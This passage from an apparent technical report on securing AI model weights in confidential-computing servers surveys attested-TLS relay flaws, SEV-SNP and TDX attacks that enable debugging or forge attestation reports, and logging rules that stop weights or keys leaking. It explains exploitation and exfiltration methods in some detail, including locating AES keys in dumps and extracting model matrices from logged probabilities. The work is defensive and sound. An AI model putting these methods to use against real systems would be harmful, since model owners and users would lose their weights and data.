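The problem goes beyond one product. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working draft by Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), covers seven ways of tying an attestation report to a TLS connection during the handshake. Researchers modelled each one in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, and found that all seven allow relaying. The models cover connections in which the TLS server provides the report. The guest usually connects to the key-release service as a client, so the results don't apply directly, but a service that doesn't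 check whether the report belongs to the connection could also allow relaying.

The release rule above defends against relay attacks in two ways. First, the service encrypts the weight key with the public key named in the report, so an attacker who only forwards messages cannot decrypt it. Second, the report contains the exporter. A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so the guest's exporter would not match the service's, even if the attacker had stolen the guest's TLS key.

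The guest has to compute the exporter after the handshake, when both ends have agreed on the final keys. An "early exporter", available during the handshake, was one of the seven methods that failed. Sardar and colleagues recommend moving attestation to after the handshake for this reason. They add that any service that repeats its checks needs post-handshake attestation anyway.

The researchers first told a vendor about the flaw in October 2025. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a series of messages to an IETF mailing list, lists Meta's system for processing private messages and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. Sardar noted that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system but missed the attack because the review did not include this kind of formal modelling.

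Most of the public response came in July 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had its implementation archived on 22 July, and a proposed standard for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory on 29 July. A newer proposal adds a second attestation after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues argue that the second attestation may be enough to prevent relaying and makes the first unnecessary.

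Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, agrees that the products need a better way to tie a report to a connection, but says the flaw is not in the hardware that signs the reports. His company, Anjuna, benefits from that distinction because it sells a competing design that it says already avoids the problem. The distinction is still correct, so a model owner can fix the problem in the key-release software without replacing any processors. More fixes may be necessary, since Sardar and colleagues expect ten further CVEs for attestation during the handshake, with preliminary severity scores of up to 9.8 out of 10.

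## When a compromised host switches debugging on or goes around it

A key-release service can refuse machines that have debugging on, but this protects the weights only if debugging stays off afterwards. AMD specifies that a guest's policy never changes, but in 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks, named Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, in which a hostile host switched debugging on for SEV-SNP guests that had started with it off.

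In all four, the attacker controls the hypervisor. Fabricked and Mior also require control of the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against such attackers. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists among the threats a cloud provider that runs malicious hypervisors, installs malicious devices and misconfigures the platform.

### Why the policy can change

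A guest's policy is stored in its encrypted context page in ordinary memory. AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each page, stops the hypervisor and its devices from writing to the context page.

Encryption alone is a weak defence here because, as with TDX above, random changes to the ciphertext turn the debug bit on about half the time. The policy's security therefore depends on the RMP.

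The secure processor sets up the RMP and reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The host configures some of this network, for example when it assigns addresses to devices. The researchers' *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes the general problem as a gap between designing such networks for speed and for security. Each attack uses the host's influence over the network to break a different assumption the secure processor makes about memory.

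| | Fabricked | BreakFAST | Staleus | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control needed | Hypervisor and BIOS | Hypervisor | Hypervisor | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device |
| Processors tested | Zen 5 EPYC | Zen 4 and Zen 5 EPYC | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What the host gained | Memory access and forged reports | Memory access and forged reports | Memory access | Memory access and forged reports |
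| Assumption that failed | A finished write has reached memory | A request for memory goes to memory | The secure processor and the main cores see the same data | Data read back from an address comes from memory |

### Three ways to mislead the secure processor

*Fabricked* (2026), by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows that a malicious BIOS can misdirect the secure processor's writes during RMP setup. The writes disappear, but the firmware reports that SEV-SNP has started correctly. The hypervisor can then read and write guests' memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the team switched debugging on after a guest had passed attestation, and the guest did not detect it.

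Reading each value back after writing it would catch writes that disappear. *Mior* (2026) suggests that the secure processor does this, so its attack redirected the processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controlled, which could return the expected values. Start-up finished without errors, although part of the real RMP was still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

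The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers used Mior to enable debugging on a guest that had it disabled, then read and wrote the guest's memory with AMD's own debug commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with ciphertext hiding on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be vulnerable, but couldn't test them because they had no setup that let them change the BIOS.

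*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) interferes with the data the secure processor reads and writes, without redirecting its requests. The main processor cores keep recent data in caches, and the secure processor normally checks those caches before using the copy in memory. A hostile hypervisor can turn this check off. The secure processor then works with out-of-date data, and a core's cached copy can later overwrite what the secure processor has written. The host can use this to forge the guest's context page and switch debugging on. The attack requires no change to the BIOS and no particular software in the guest.

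A year earlier, the same group's *RMPocalypse* (2025) had also enabled debugging on production guests. It exploited the main cores' ability to control part of the RMP while the secure processor was setting it up. That makes five separate flaws in a little over a year. One group found most of them by studying one part of AMD's design closely, so they are weak evidence of how AMD compares with Intel, but they do suggest that a model owner should expect more flaws.

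The flaws also show a disadvantage of AMD's coprocessor compared with Intel's software module. A coprocessor avoids sharing a core with hostile software, but it must reach memory over connections that the host can partly configure. Schlüter and Shinde say Staleus does not apply to TDX, because TDX does not rely on such a coprocessor. It is still unknown whether a hostile host could mount an attack like BreakFAST on Intel processors.

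### BreakFAST's measurements

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that the secure processor uses the highest privileges on the chip for all its memory requests, even routine ones it makes for the hypervisor. It also found that the hypervisor can move the addresses of some of the chip's internal components so that they overlap with main memory. A routine write by the secure processor then goes to the component, which accepts it because of the secure processor's privileges. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged party to act for it by mistake.

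The team used the method to turn off the check that keeps devices away from guests' memory. An ordinary gaming GPU under the host's control could then alter a victim guest's encrypted policy. Turning off the check took 133 ms on average, and the host had to do it only once after each server restart.

The team then measured how long it took to enable debugging in 100,000 trials, all of which succeeded. On average, a trial took 2.04 attempts and 3.2 ms. The longest took 18 attempts and 25 ms.

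These numbers are close to what we would expect if each attempt had a one-in-two chance of success. The probability that the first success comes on attempt *n* is (1/2)^*n*, which gives an average of 2 attempts. The probability that a trial needs at least 18 attempts is (1/2)^17, or 1 in 131,072. The chance that at least one of 100,000 trials takes that long is about 53%, so a maximum of 18 is unsurprising.

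However, the average of 2.04 is slightly too high, since with so many trials, chance alone should rarely move it more than 0.01 from 2. It implies a success rate of about 49% per attempt. Giersfeld and colleagues treat this as a match with 50%, and the difference doesn't help a defender.

The 3.2 ms is only the time it takes to switch debugging on. The host still has to find and read the weight key. If the guest has already wiped the key, the host can turn to the GPU session keys or the model server, as described earlier.

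The paper lists the two processors as an EPYC 9135 and, for Zen 4, an EPYC 9124, but the project's website, *BreakFAST* (2026), lists the Zen 4 model as an EPYC 9334. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that both generations are vulnerable.

### A later report cannot show a change that the host has undone

An attestation report shows the policy at the time the firmware produces the report. In BreakFAST, the host pauses the guest before enabling debugging and restores the original policy before resuming the guest. The guest cannot request a report while it is paused, and any report it requests afterwards correctly shows that debugging is off.

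Giersfeld and colleagues call the attack "practically undetectable". The pauses could show up as delays, but guests also pause in normal operation, so an operator who saw a request take 30 ms longer than usual would have no reason to suspect theft.

More frequent attestation does not solve this, even at one check per second, because the guest has to be running to take part. Repeated checks do catch a host that leaves debugging on, and they may catch one that restores the policy carelessly. AMD encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so altering the debug bit also scrambles the bits around it, and a service that compares the whole policy with an approved value would detect the damage.

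The minimum firmware version in the release rule still helps against flaws that AMD has fixed, but not against one that only the attacker knows about.

### Debug commands in the attacker's own guest

BreakFAST is an exception to the rule that a test guest with debugging on is no danger to a production guest on the same server. The host launched its own guest with debugging on and called the debug commands on it. The commands passed the firmware's checks because the guest allowed debugging. However, the host had redirected the memory requests, so the commands altered the chip's settings, including those that protect every other guest.

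Asking the host owner to keep debug guests off production servers would not prevent this, since a hostile host can launch one at any time. The key-release service would not detect that guest either, because the guest never requests a key.

The attack did not require the debug commands. Giersfeld and colleagues also made it work with SNP_PAGE_MOVE, a command that moves a guest's pages around in memory. They preferred the debug commands because those let the host supply and receive plaintext directly. With SNP_PAGE_MOVE, the host would also need software running in its own guest, which would be easy to write.

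AMD does not appear to offer a switch that disables the debug commands for a whole server. Each guest's policy sets the permission, and Giersfeld and colleagues do not propose a server-wide switch among their remedies. One would still be useful, because in all these attacks the host changed the victim's policy and then used the debug commands to read the victim's memory. The switch would have to be impossible for the host to reverse without a restart, and the attestation report would have to show whether the commands were disabled. Even so, a host that could corrupt the RMP might find another way to read the guest's memory, and it could probably still forge reports.

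### Fixes from AMD

AMD has acknowledged the flaws and has issued advisories or fixes for all four attacks:

- For Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well as the Zen 5 processors that the researchers tested.
- For BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972), AMD published bulletin AMD-SB-3030.
- For Staleus (CVE-2025-54509), AMD issued an advisory and accepted that the attack falls within what SEV-SNP should prevent.
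- For Mior, AMD lists firmware for the secure processor dated 12 August 2026. It plans to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December.

A fix takes a long time to reach a server. The researchers reported BreakFAST to AMD on 26 September 2025 and kept it secret until 12 May 2026. Mior became public in November, before AMD was due to deliver the platform firmware. Customers then need a BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, and on a rented server the host owner has to install it.

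The model owner cannot install the fix but can withhold the key until the host owner installs it. To do this, the model owner has to know which version number in the attestation report shows that the fix is present. The report includes such a number for the secure processor's firmware. If part of a fix comes in the BIOS, the model owner should ask AMD or the server maker whether the report would show that this part is missing.

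A fix for one of these attacks may not stop the next. The Mior team says that its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and to the fix for it. Giersfeld and colleagues therefore propose changes that would remove the underlying weaknesses:

- The secure processor could use lower privileges for routine requests that it makes for the hypervisor, although this might require new hardware.
- It could lock the addresses of the chip's internal components before any untrusted software starts, and check that they do not overlap with memory.
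- The interconnect could refuse to send a request marked for main memory to anything else.

Any one of these should stop BreakFAST, but the team could not test them because only AMD can change the parts involved. The second also has to cover components that AMD has not documented publicly.

### Routes that do not depend on AMD's debug setting

A hostile host can also attack a guest without changing AMD's debug setting. The attacks below threaten the weights because each can give the attacker a key, control of the guest, or a false attestation report.

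Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a host running code on one thread of a processor core can shift the stack pointer of a guest running on the other thread. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue after each function. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the team recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, bypassed the password check for remote login, and ran its own code in a guest's kernel. Code in the kernel can read the weights in plaintext, and the debug bit stays at 0 throughout.

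*SKYFALL* (2026), by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, shows that a host can recover guest data left in the processor's cache. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor has already cached some of the guest's saved state and does not clean it up as usual. The host can recover this data because the processor's shortcut for finding cached data confuses some addresses. The team obtained saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest. To get the key, the team made the guest's kernel pause while the key was in the registers, but it says a real attacker could instead advance the guest in small steps until the key appeared. A guest that decrypts 1 TB of weight files would probably have the weight key in its registers many times.

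TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot, and says the attack takes three minutes. The device records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, and the researchers used this traffic to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, even on fully updated machines.

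In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that drops writes to memory. Memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers does not check whether data is current, so the processor accepts the old contents as current. On Intel, the team gained control of the tables that map a guest's private memory. The effect on AMD is more limited.

On Intel, DDRop turns on the debug setting by altering the encrypted attributes of a TDX guest, with a 50% chance of setting the debug bit at each attempt. It then reads the guest's memory and restores the original attributes, so the change does not appear in later reports. The attack works in TDX's default memory-protection mode. The stronger cryptographic integrity mode prevents it but still allows attackers to forge the measurement of their own guest.

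The last route is to extract AMD's root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this on EPYC Milan (Zen 3) chips using only software. The chip combines this secret with its firmware version to produce the key that signs reports. AMD intended this to stop a host from claiming to run newer firmware than it does. Someone who has the secret can compute the signing key for any version, so requiring a minimum firmware version offers no protection.

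| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What the attacker gets | Repair | Maker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Software only | Keys and control of the guest | AMD microcode, July and October 2025 | AMD rates it medium severity |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Software only | Registers and keys | AMD microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | AMD assigned CVE-2026-40671 |
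| TEE.fail | Kernel and brief physical access | Cheap, off-the-shelf parts | Keys, including some that sign reports | AMD plans none | AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop | Hypervisor, BIOS and brief physical access | $159 in parts | On Intel, guest memory and forged reports | No simple software fix | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Root-secret extraction | An EPYC Milan server | Software only | Forged reports for that chip | An update cannot replace a stolen secret | AMD advertises protection against firmware rollback |

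The $159 for DDRop is the cost of parts for each device when ten are built. It excludes labour and research, but the team has published the design, so anyone copying it can skip most of the research.

### What the makers' exclusions mean for a model owner

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. For a model owner, "out of scope" means that no fix is coming and that someone other than the chipmaker has to provide the protection, usually with locks, cameras and careful hiring.

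How much this matters depends on who owns the server. An intruder who takes over a hypervisor remotely cannot install a circuit board, but a rogue technician or a supplier who handles the server before delivery can. A customer running the model on its own premises has both the physical access and the control of the hypervisor that DDRop requires.

Customers are also partly responsible for preventing some software attacks. The PowerHooK attack extracts secrets by measuring the processor's power use. AMD considers it another way to exploit known weaknesses, and says that on SEV-SNP it needs access to RAPL, the processor's interface for measuring and limiting power. The customer's guest policy can require the server to turn RAPL off.

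A model owner who wants more protection than 0x30000 provides could ask for 0x1820000. This policy still forbids debugging and migration agents. It also forbids multithreading, which StackWarp needs, and requires the server to have RAPL off and ciphertext hiding on. Turning off multithreading will probably reduce processor performance somewhat, though the effect may be small for a service that does most of its work on GPUs. The key-release service has to check these bits too. The stricter policy would not have stopped Mior, which worked with ciphertext hiding on.

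### How a forged report decrypts the weights

The key-release service relies entirely on the reports because it cannot inspect the machine that requests the key. It encrypts the weight key for whichever public key the reports contain. An attacker who can forge a report with the right contents can therefore get the weight key from the service and decrypt the weights without reading the memory of a guest that is serving the model.

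BreakFAST, Fabricked and Mior can make a malicious guest report an approved measurement, and DDRop can do the same on Intel. In the running example, the host owner could write a guest that copies the weight key to a shared page, then give it the measurement 7c41…, which the model owner has approved. The processor's signature would be genuine and the policy would be 0x30000. The nonce and exporter would also match, because the malicious guest is at the other end of the connection. Giersfeld and colleagues replaced a measurement in this way 100,000 times. Every replacement succeeded, and the average time was 1.1 ms.

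Checking the GPUs would not help either. The host owner has eight real GPUs and can attach them to the malicious guest in confidential mode, so their reports would be genuine too.

Requiring a minimum firmware version should still block most of these attacks once AMD has fixed the flaw, because an attacker who has changed the measurement still needs the vulnerable firmware to sign the report. An attacker with a stolen root secret or signing key does not need that firmware and can write the whole report on an ordinary computer, with any measurement, policy and public key.

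The model owner can limit the damage from stolen secrets by refusing Milan processors. It can also accept reports only from an agreed list of chips. Each AMD chip has its own signing key, so a secret extracted from a second-hand server would then be useless. The host owner could still extract the secret of a chip on the list.

Separate weight keys for each site would limit what an attacker can obtain with one forged report. Unlike an attack on a running guest, the theft may also show up in the service's records. If 12 machines started on Monday and the service released 13 keys, somebody should investigate the extra request. A careful attacker would avoid this by substituting the malicious guest at a scheduled restart, when a request from that machine would be normal. The real guest would then not get its key, and the operator might notice that a machine had failed to start or had started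 twice.

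## Choosing which logs, metrics and crash reports may leave

If the guest writes the weight key to a log, a hostile host can get the key without breaking the processor's protection. The model owner and the serving operator therefore have to agree on what each diagnostic channel may carry and put those rules in the guest's image, so that the measurement covers them.

### What each channel can contain

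Besides the GPU diagnostics described earlier, a serving machine usually has seven channels:

| Channel | What it can contain | Where it goes | Can the host read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Errors, settings, prompts and any variable a programmer chose to print | Files in the guest, and usually a log server | Yes, if the guest stores or sends them unencrypted |
| Metrics | Numbers such as requests per second or memory in use | The model server's memory, until a collector asks for them | Yes, if the collector runs on the host |
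| Request traces | The time each step of a request took, plus attached details such as prompts or output probabilities | A tracing server | Yes, if the guest sends them unencrypted |
| Serial console | Startup messages, crash messages, sometimes a login prompt | A virtual device that the host provides | Yes, every character |
| Kernel messages | Driver errors, memory addresses, register contents after a crash | A buffer in the guest's memory, and often the serial console | Only the copies that leave the guest |
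| Core dumps | The memory of one failed program | The guest's disk, or a crash collector | Yes, if the guest stores or sends them unencrypted |
| Memory snapshots | All of the guest's memory | The host's disk or the guest's, depending on which one takes the snapshot | A snapshot by the host holds ciphertext if debugging is off; one by the guest holds plaintext |

The host emulates the guest's serial console and receives whatever the guest prints there, which is easy to overlook because the console looks like part of the guest. Linux often copies kernel messages to the console, and after a crash these can include register contents, which may hold part of a key.

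Secrets usually end up in application logs through carelessness. Many programs print their settings at startup, so if the operator passed the weight key to the model server as a setting, the first page of the log may contain it.

A core dump is more dangerous than a log or metric because nobody chooses its contents. If the model server fails while loading the weights, its dump will probably contain the weight key, the GPU session keys and some of the weights.

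A guest can also have outputs that its designers didn't plan. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) is a review by the security company NCC Group of Meta's system for summarising WhatsApp messages. The reviewers found that the guest started any network interface the hypervisor offered it, so private data could have left through an extra one. Meta fixed this, and the guest now communicates only through virtio sockets, a direct channel between guest and host.

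### How long a hidden copy takes

Suppose someone has altered the model server to hide the weights in its logs. The time this takes is the amount of data divided by the rate at which it leaves:

| Outgoing rate | Machines | 1 TB of weights | 32-byte weight key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 1 | 11.6 days | 0.03 ms |
| 10 kB/s | 1 | 3.2 years | 3.2 ms |
| 10 kB/s each | 100 | 11.6 days | 3.2 ms |
| 1 byte per minute | 1 | 1.9 million years | 32 minutes |

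At 10 kB/s, one machine would take 3.2 years to send out a copy of the model, which may be obsolete by then. But every machine holds the whole model, so 100 machines can each send a different hundredth and finish in 11.6 days. The limit therefore has to apply to all the machines together. To keep the time at 3.2 years, each of the 100 machines may send only 100 bytes per second, about one line of text.

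A thief can also halve the time needed to send out the weights by rounding each one from eight bits to four, though this somewhat lowers the model's quality.

The limit has to count everything that leaves, including the model's answers. If a machine produces 5,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each, its answers alone come to 20 kB/s. Someone who controls the model server could hide data in those answers without touching the logs.

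The protection a limit gives also depends on whether it runs on the host or inside the guest. The host carries the guest's traffic, so it can still enforce the limit if an outsider has broken into the guest. If the host is the attacker, only a limit inside the guest helps, and only while the guest's software is intact.

### Where a rate limit fails

No practical rate limit protects the weight key, which is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits in one log line.

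A rate limit on logs, metrics, traces and console output can protect the weights, but protecting the key requires a content rule in every channel, specifying what a message may contain. For example, the rule may allow only the text "could not load file" followed by a file number.

Core dumps and memory snapshots need stricter treatment. A full 1 TB snapshot would take 3.2 years to send at 10 kB/s, so a rate limit low enough to protect the weights makes the snapshot useless for repairs. Cutting the dump to 1 MB might remove the weights but leave the encryption key.

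Finding a key in a dump is not hard. If the files are encrypted with AES-256, a common cipher, the guest uses a fixed rule to expand the 32-byte key into 240 bytes of working values. A search program can look for 240 bytes that obey the rule, and the first 32 are normally the key.

Wiping the key once the weights are loaded shortens the period in which a dump can reveal it. A model owner can also keep keys out of the program that is likely to crash. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes holding attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input. Apple uses this for keys that protect user requests, but a model owner could use a similar VM to decrypt the weight files. A dump of the model server might then contain weights but not the key that decrypts all of them.

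Content rules mainly prevent accidental leaks. A malicious program inside the guest can follow the rules and still send out the key, for example by encoding it in the last digits of response times. Keeping such a program out depends on the model owner's review of the guest image.

### Output probabilities in the logs

Some logged data reveals part of a model without containing a copy of its weights. Output probabilities are the best-documented example.

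A language model picks its next token, a word or part of one, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. To calculate the scores, it multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token. If someone collects the scores for many outputs and puts them side by side in a matrix *Z*, then

*Z* = *WG*

where each column of *G* contains the internal numbers for one output. *G* has only *h* rows. The rank of *Z*, which is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others, therefore stops growing at *h*, however many outputs are collected.

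In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to attack commercial models through their ordinary customer interfaces. They collected outputs until the rank stopped growing, which gave them *h*, then used a standard matrix factorisation to recover *W*, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. The services showed only the few highest probabilities, so the researchers used logit bias, a setting that raises a chosen token's score, to see the probabilities of other tokens.

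The team recovered this matrix for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20 and found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers from using logit bias to expose hidden probabilities.

Those changes limit what customers receive but not what a server writes to its own logs. An engineer investigating strange answers may record the full list of probabilities for each token, and anyone who reads that trace can skip the logit-bias step. Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits because the two differ only by one constant per output.

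Suppose the trillion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and *h* is 8,192. An attacker needs slightly more than 8,192 lists. At four bytes per number, the lists total about 4.2 GB, which takes 70 minutes to send at 1 MB/s or just under five days at 10 kB/s. The attacker would then have a version of a matrix with about a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the model.

Logs that include probabilities for tokens the model did not choose can reveal a small part of the model, though the rest stays hidden. The operator can avoid this by recording only the probability of the chosen token. Prompts and answers also need a rule about what may leave, partly because a competitor could use a large collection of them to train an imitation.

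### Timing and load

Metrics can reveal a model's design. If all eight GPUs report 125 GB of weights in memory, the model takes up 1 TB, which is a trillion parameters at one byte each. Generation speed can reveal the maximum number of those parameters used in each step. A B200 reads its memory at about 8 TB/s, so eight of them can read roughly 64 GB in a millisecond. If the metrics show that the machine generated a token in 1 ms, it used at most roughly 64 GB of weights, or 64 billion parameters, for that step.

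A competitor might value this information, but it doesn't help anyone reconstruct the weights. The same kind of leak is more serious for users. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's system did not pad messages to hide their length, so an observer could learn something from the size of the encrypted traffic. Cohere lists timing, sizes and the model's name among the risks that its encrypted hosting service does not fully remove.

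Coarser metrics reduce these leaks. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes exporting processor and memory use for the whole guest, not for each program, and only at intervals Meta considers safe. Meta also hides the size of the traffic between its main service and the models that classify content, because the size might reveal how a model classified a message.

### How Apple, Meta and Google restrict operators

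Apple, Meta and Google each run a service that processes private data from people's phones on a server and is supposed to hide that data from the company's own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Meta's white paper and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describe the rules for engineers who keep these services running.

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs | No general-purpose logging; only entries specified in advance | Only lines that match an approved pattern | No export by default; redaction where programs handle user data |
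| Metrics | Specified in advance | All application counters and a few system metrics | Export rules for each item; anonymous statistics for analytics |
| Crash evidence | Data on the local disk becomes unreadable after a restart | Backtraces with unidentified entries removed | Core dumps disabled |
| Operator login | No remote shell or debugger | No remote login or console in production | No shell, even in an emergency |

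Apple has the simplest rule. Engineers decide in advance which fields may leave, and those fields go through several independent reviews. Nobody can load a debugger later, because the machine runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. Apple says it is this strict because an administrator with emergency access could accidentally copy user data while trying to save data from a failing server.

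Apple kept the ban on privileged access when it extended the service to Google's cloud in 2026, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. The ban covers the host's firmware and operating system as well as the guest. However, Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

Meta lets engineers keep ordinary text logs, but filters them before they leave:

1. An application in the guest prints a line.
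2. A logging program writes the complete line to a file that stays inside the guest.
3. The logging program also passes the line to an exporter, which compares it with a list of approved patterns.
4. If the line matches, the exporter sends it to a gateway outside the guest. Otherwise the exporter drops it.

The patterns are part of the guest's image, so the attestation report covers them, and changing one requires a code review. Operating-system logs never leave. For logs with fixed fields, Meta relies on each application to remove sensitive details before it sends them, so a programmer's mistake there could expose more.

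Meta's filter doesn't apply during startup. The guest can export logs without restriction until it has generated its TLS key pair and linked the pair to the attestation report, and it cannot return to this phase later. These logs help engineers find out why a guest won't start, but exporting them without restriction is safe only if the guest receives no secrets during this phase.

Meta also removes entries from the backtraces in its crash reports if they don't match a known function. If a bug has overwritten the stack, a backtrace may contain user data instead of function addresses. Each entry is eight bytes long on a 64-bit processor, so four could hold a complete weight key.

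Google handles most log messages automatically. When a program works on user data, Google's software attaches a tag that follows the work from one program to the next. If a program logs a message while the tag is present, the system keeps the fixed text the programmer wrote and removes anything filled in while the program ran. An engineer might learn that a request failed because a value was too long, but not what the value was.

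### What the auditors found

Google's rules still left one possible gap. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three programs that handle user data produced a core dump when it crashed. But Google's crash investigation tool displayed the programs' error output, which would expose any user data written there.

Google replied that its redaction already covers that output. It acknowledged that the redaction could have bugs and said that automated tests check for them. The reviewers had no direct access to Google's systems and watched the crashes over a shared screen, so their finding depends partly on Google's tools and explanations.

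Anderson and colleagues also found two settings in the model-serving program that enabled a form of remote core dump. Google said these collect only information about the crash, not memory contents. A model owner who finds "core dumps: disabled" in a configuration file should therefore cause a crash on a test machine and see what comes out.

Google applies a looser set of rules to administrators before the service loads, which allows repairs, and a stricter set while the service is running. According to Google, a machine can return to repair mode only through a fresh installation. Anderson and colleagues found the rules reasonable but did not test how Google enforces them.

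At Meta, a malicious insider could have bypassed the filter. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a guest that loaded some of its settings after the processor had measured it. The insider could have added LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load extra code when it starts. That code could have sent every message to a secret server, and the attestation report would still have been valid.

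Meta now restricts the characters that these settings may contain and rejects LD_PRELOAD by name. The flaw was one of 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were minor or informational. The same attack would work against a guest that holds weights, because code inside the model server can copy the key without using the approved log channel.

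Outsiders can check Apple's rules more directly, because Apple publishes the software images that its servers run. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has also released source code for some components, including splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs. Apple has also commissioned outside assurance, but its *SOC 3* (2026) covers the system that provisions the servers, so it is weaker evidence about the log filter than the source code.

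### What carries over to weights

All three companies built these systems to protect users' data, which differs from model weights in several ways that matter for logging.

A prompt may be only a few kilobytes long, so a rate limit does little to stop it from leaking, and the three designs rely mainly on content rules. To protect weights, a model owner should keep the content rules and also limit the total volume of data leaving all machines.

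Meta exports every application counter without filtering, because counters contain only numbers and their owners have reviewed them to exclude user data. Allowing any number is not enough to protect weights and keys, which are also numbers. Four 64-bit counters can hold the whole weight key. The model owner should approve each counter and round its value before export.

Google's tag marks work on user data, but the guest loads the weights before the first user request arrives. As Google describes it, the tag would not be present during loading, so the loader's messages would leave without redaction. A model owner who copies this method has to tag the loader too. Meta's unrestricted startup phase is easier to adapt to protecting weights because it ends before the guest can request the weight key, provided that the key-release service requires an attestation report linked to the guest's final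 key pair.

Deleting data quickly helps users much more than it helps a model owner. Apple's servers delete each request once they have answered it, so an intruder cannot read earlier ones, but the weights stay on a machine for as long as it serves the model. Apple also makes it hard to direct a particular user's requests to a compromised server. This does not protect the weights, because every server has the same ones and a thief can attack whichever server is easiest.

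Who approves the rules may also have to change. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives control of logs and their retention to the enterprise that supplies the data, although the parties agree on logging rules beforehand. When a model runs on that enterprise's own servers, the enterprise must also be kept from obtaining the weights. It should be able to remove fields that expose its users, but adding a field should require the model owner's consent.

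### What the rules cost the operator

For the running example, a reasonable set of rules would be:

| Channel | Rule | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Approved messages and fields only, at up to 100 bytes per second from each machine | Details that nobody thought to include |
| Metrics | A short list of rounded values, combined over one minute | Brief spikes |
| Request traces | Names and rounded times of steps; no prompts or probability lists | The ability to replay a failed request |
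| Serial console | Off once the guest requests the weight key | The last messages before a crash |
| Kernel messages | Only approved fault codes leave | The explanation of unfamiliar faults |
| Core dumps | Off, or encrypted to the model owner | Quick access to the failed program's memory |
| Memory snapshots | Off inside the guest | Evidence about faults that affect the whole guest |

Fixed fields are most frustrating when a new kind of fault appears. To record one more value, the operator has to change the code, build a new image and get the model owner to approve its measurement. Each machine then has to restart, request the key again and reload 1 TB of weights. The restart may also make the fault disappear before anyone has recorded it. Designers can avoid some of these rebuilds by including more fields than they expect to need, such as numbered error codes for each step of loading and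 serving.

Combining values can hide the request an engineer is looking for. If 999 requests take 0.5 seconds and one takes 30 seconds, the average is 0.53 seconds, which looks normal. A count of requests in each of ten fixed time ranges would show the slow one and reveal very little else.

Core dumps are harder to replace. Linux lets a program exclude chosen parts of its memory from a dump, so the model server can leave out the pages that hold weights and keys. The dump may still include a copy of a key from a register or a library's own memory.

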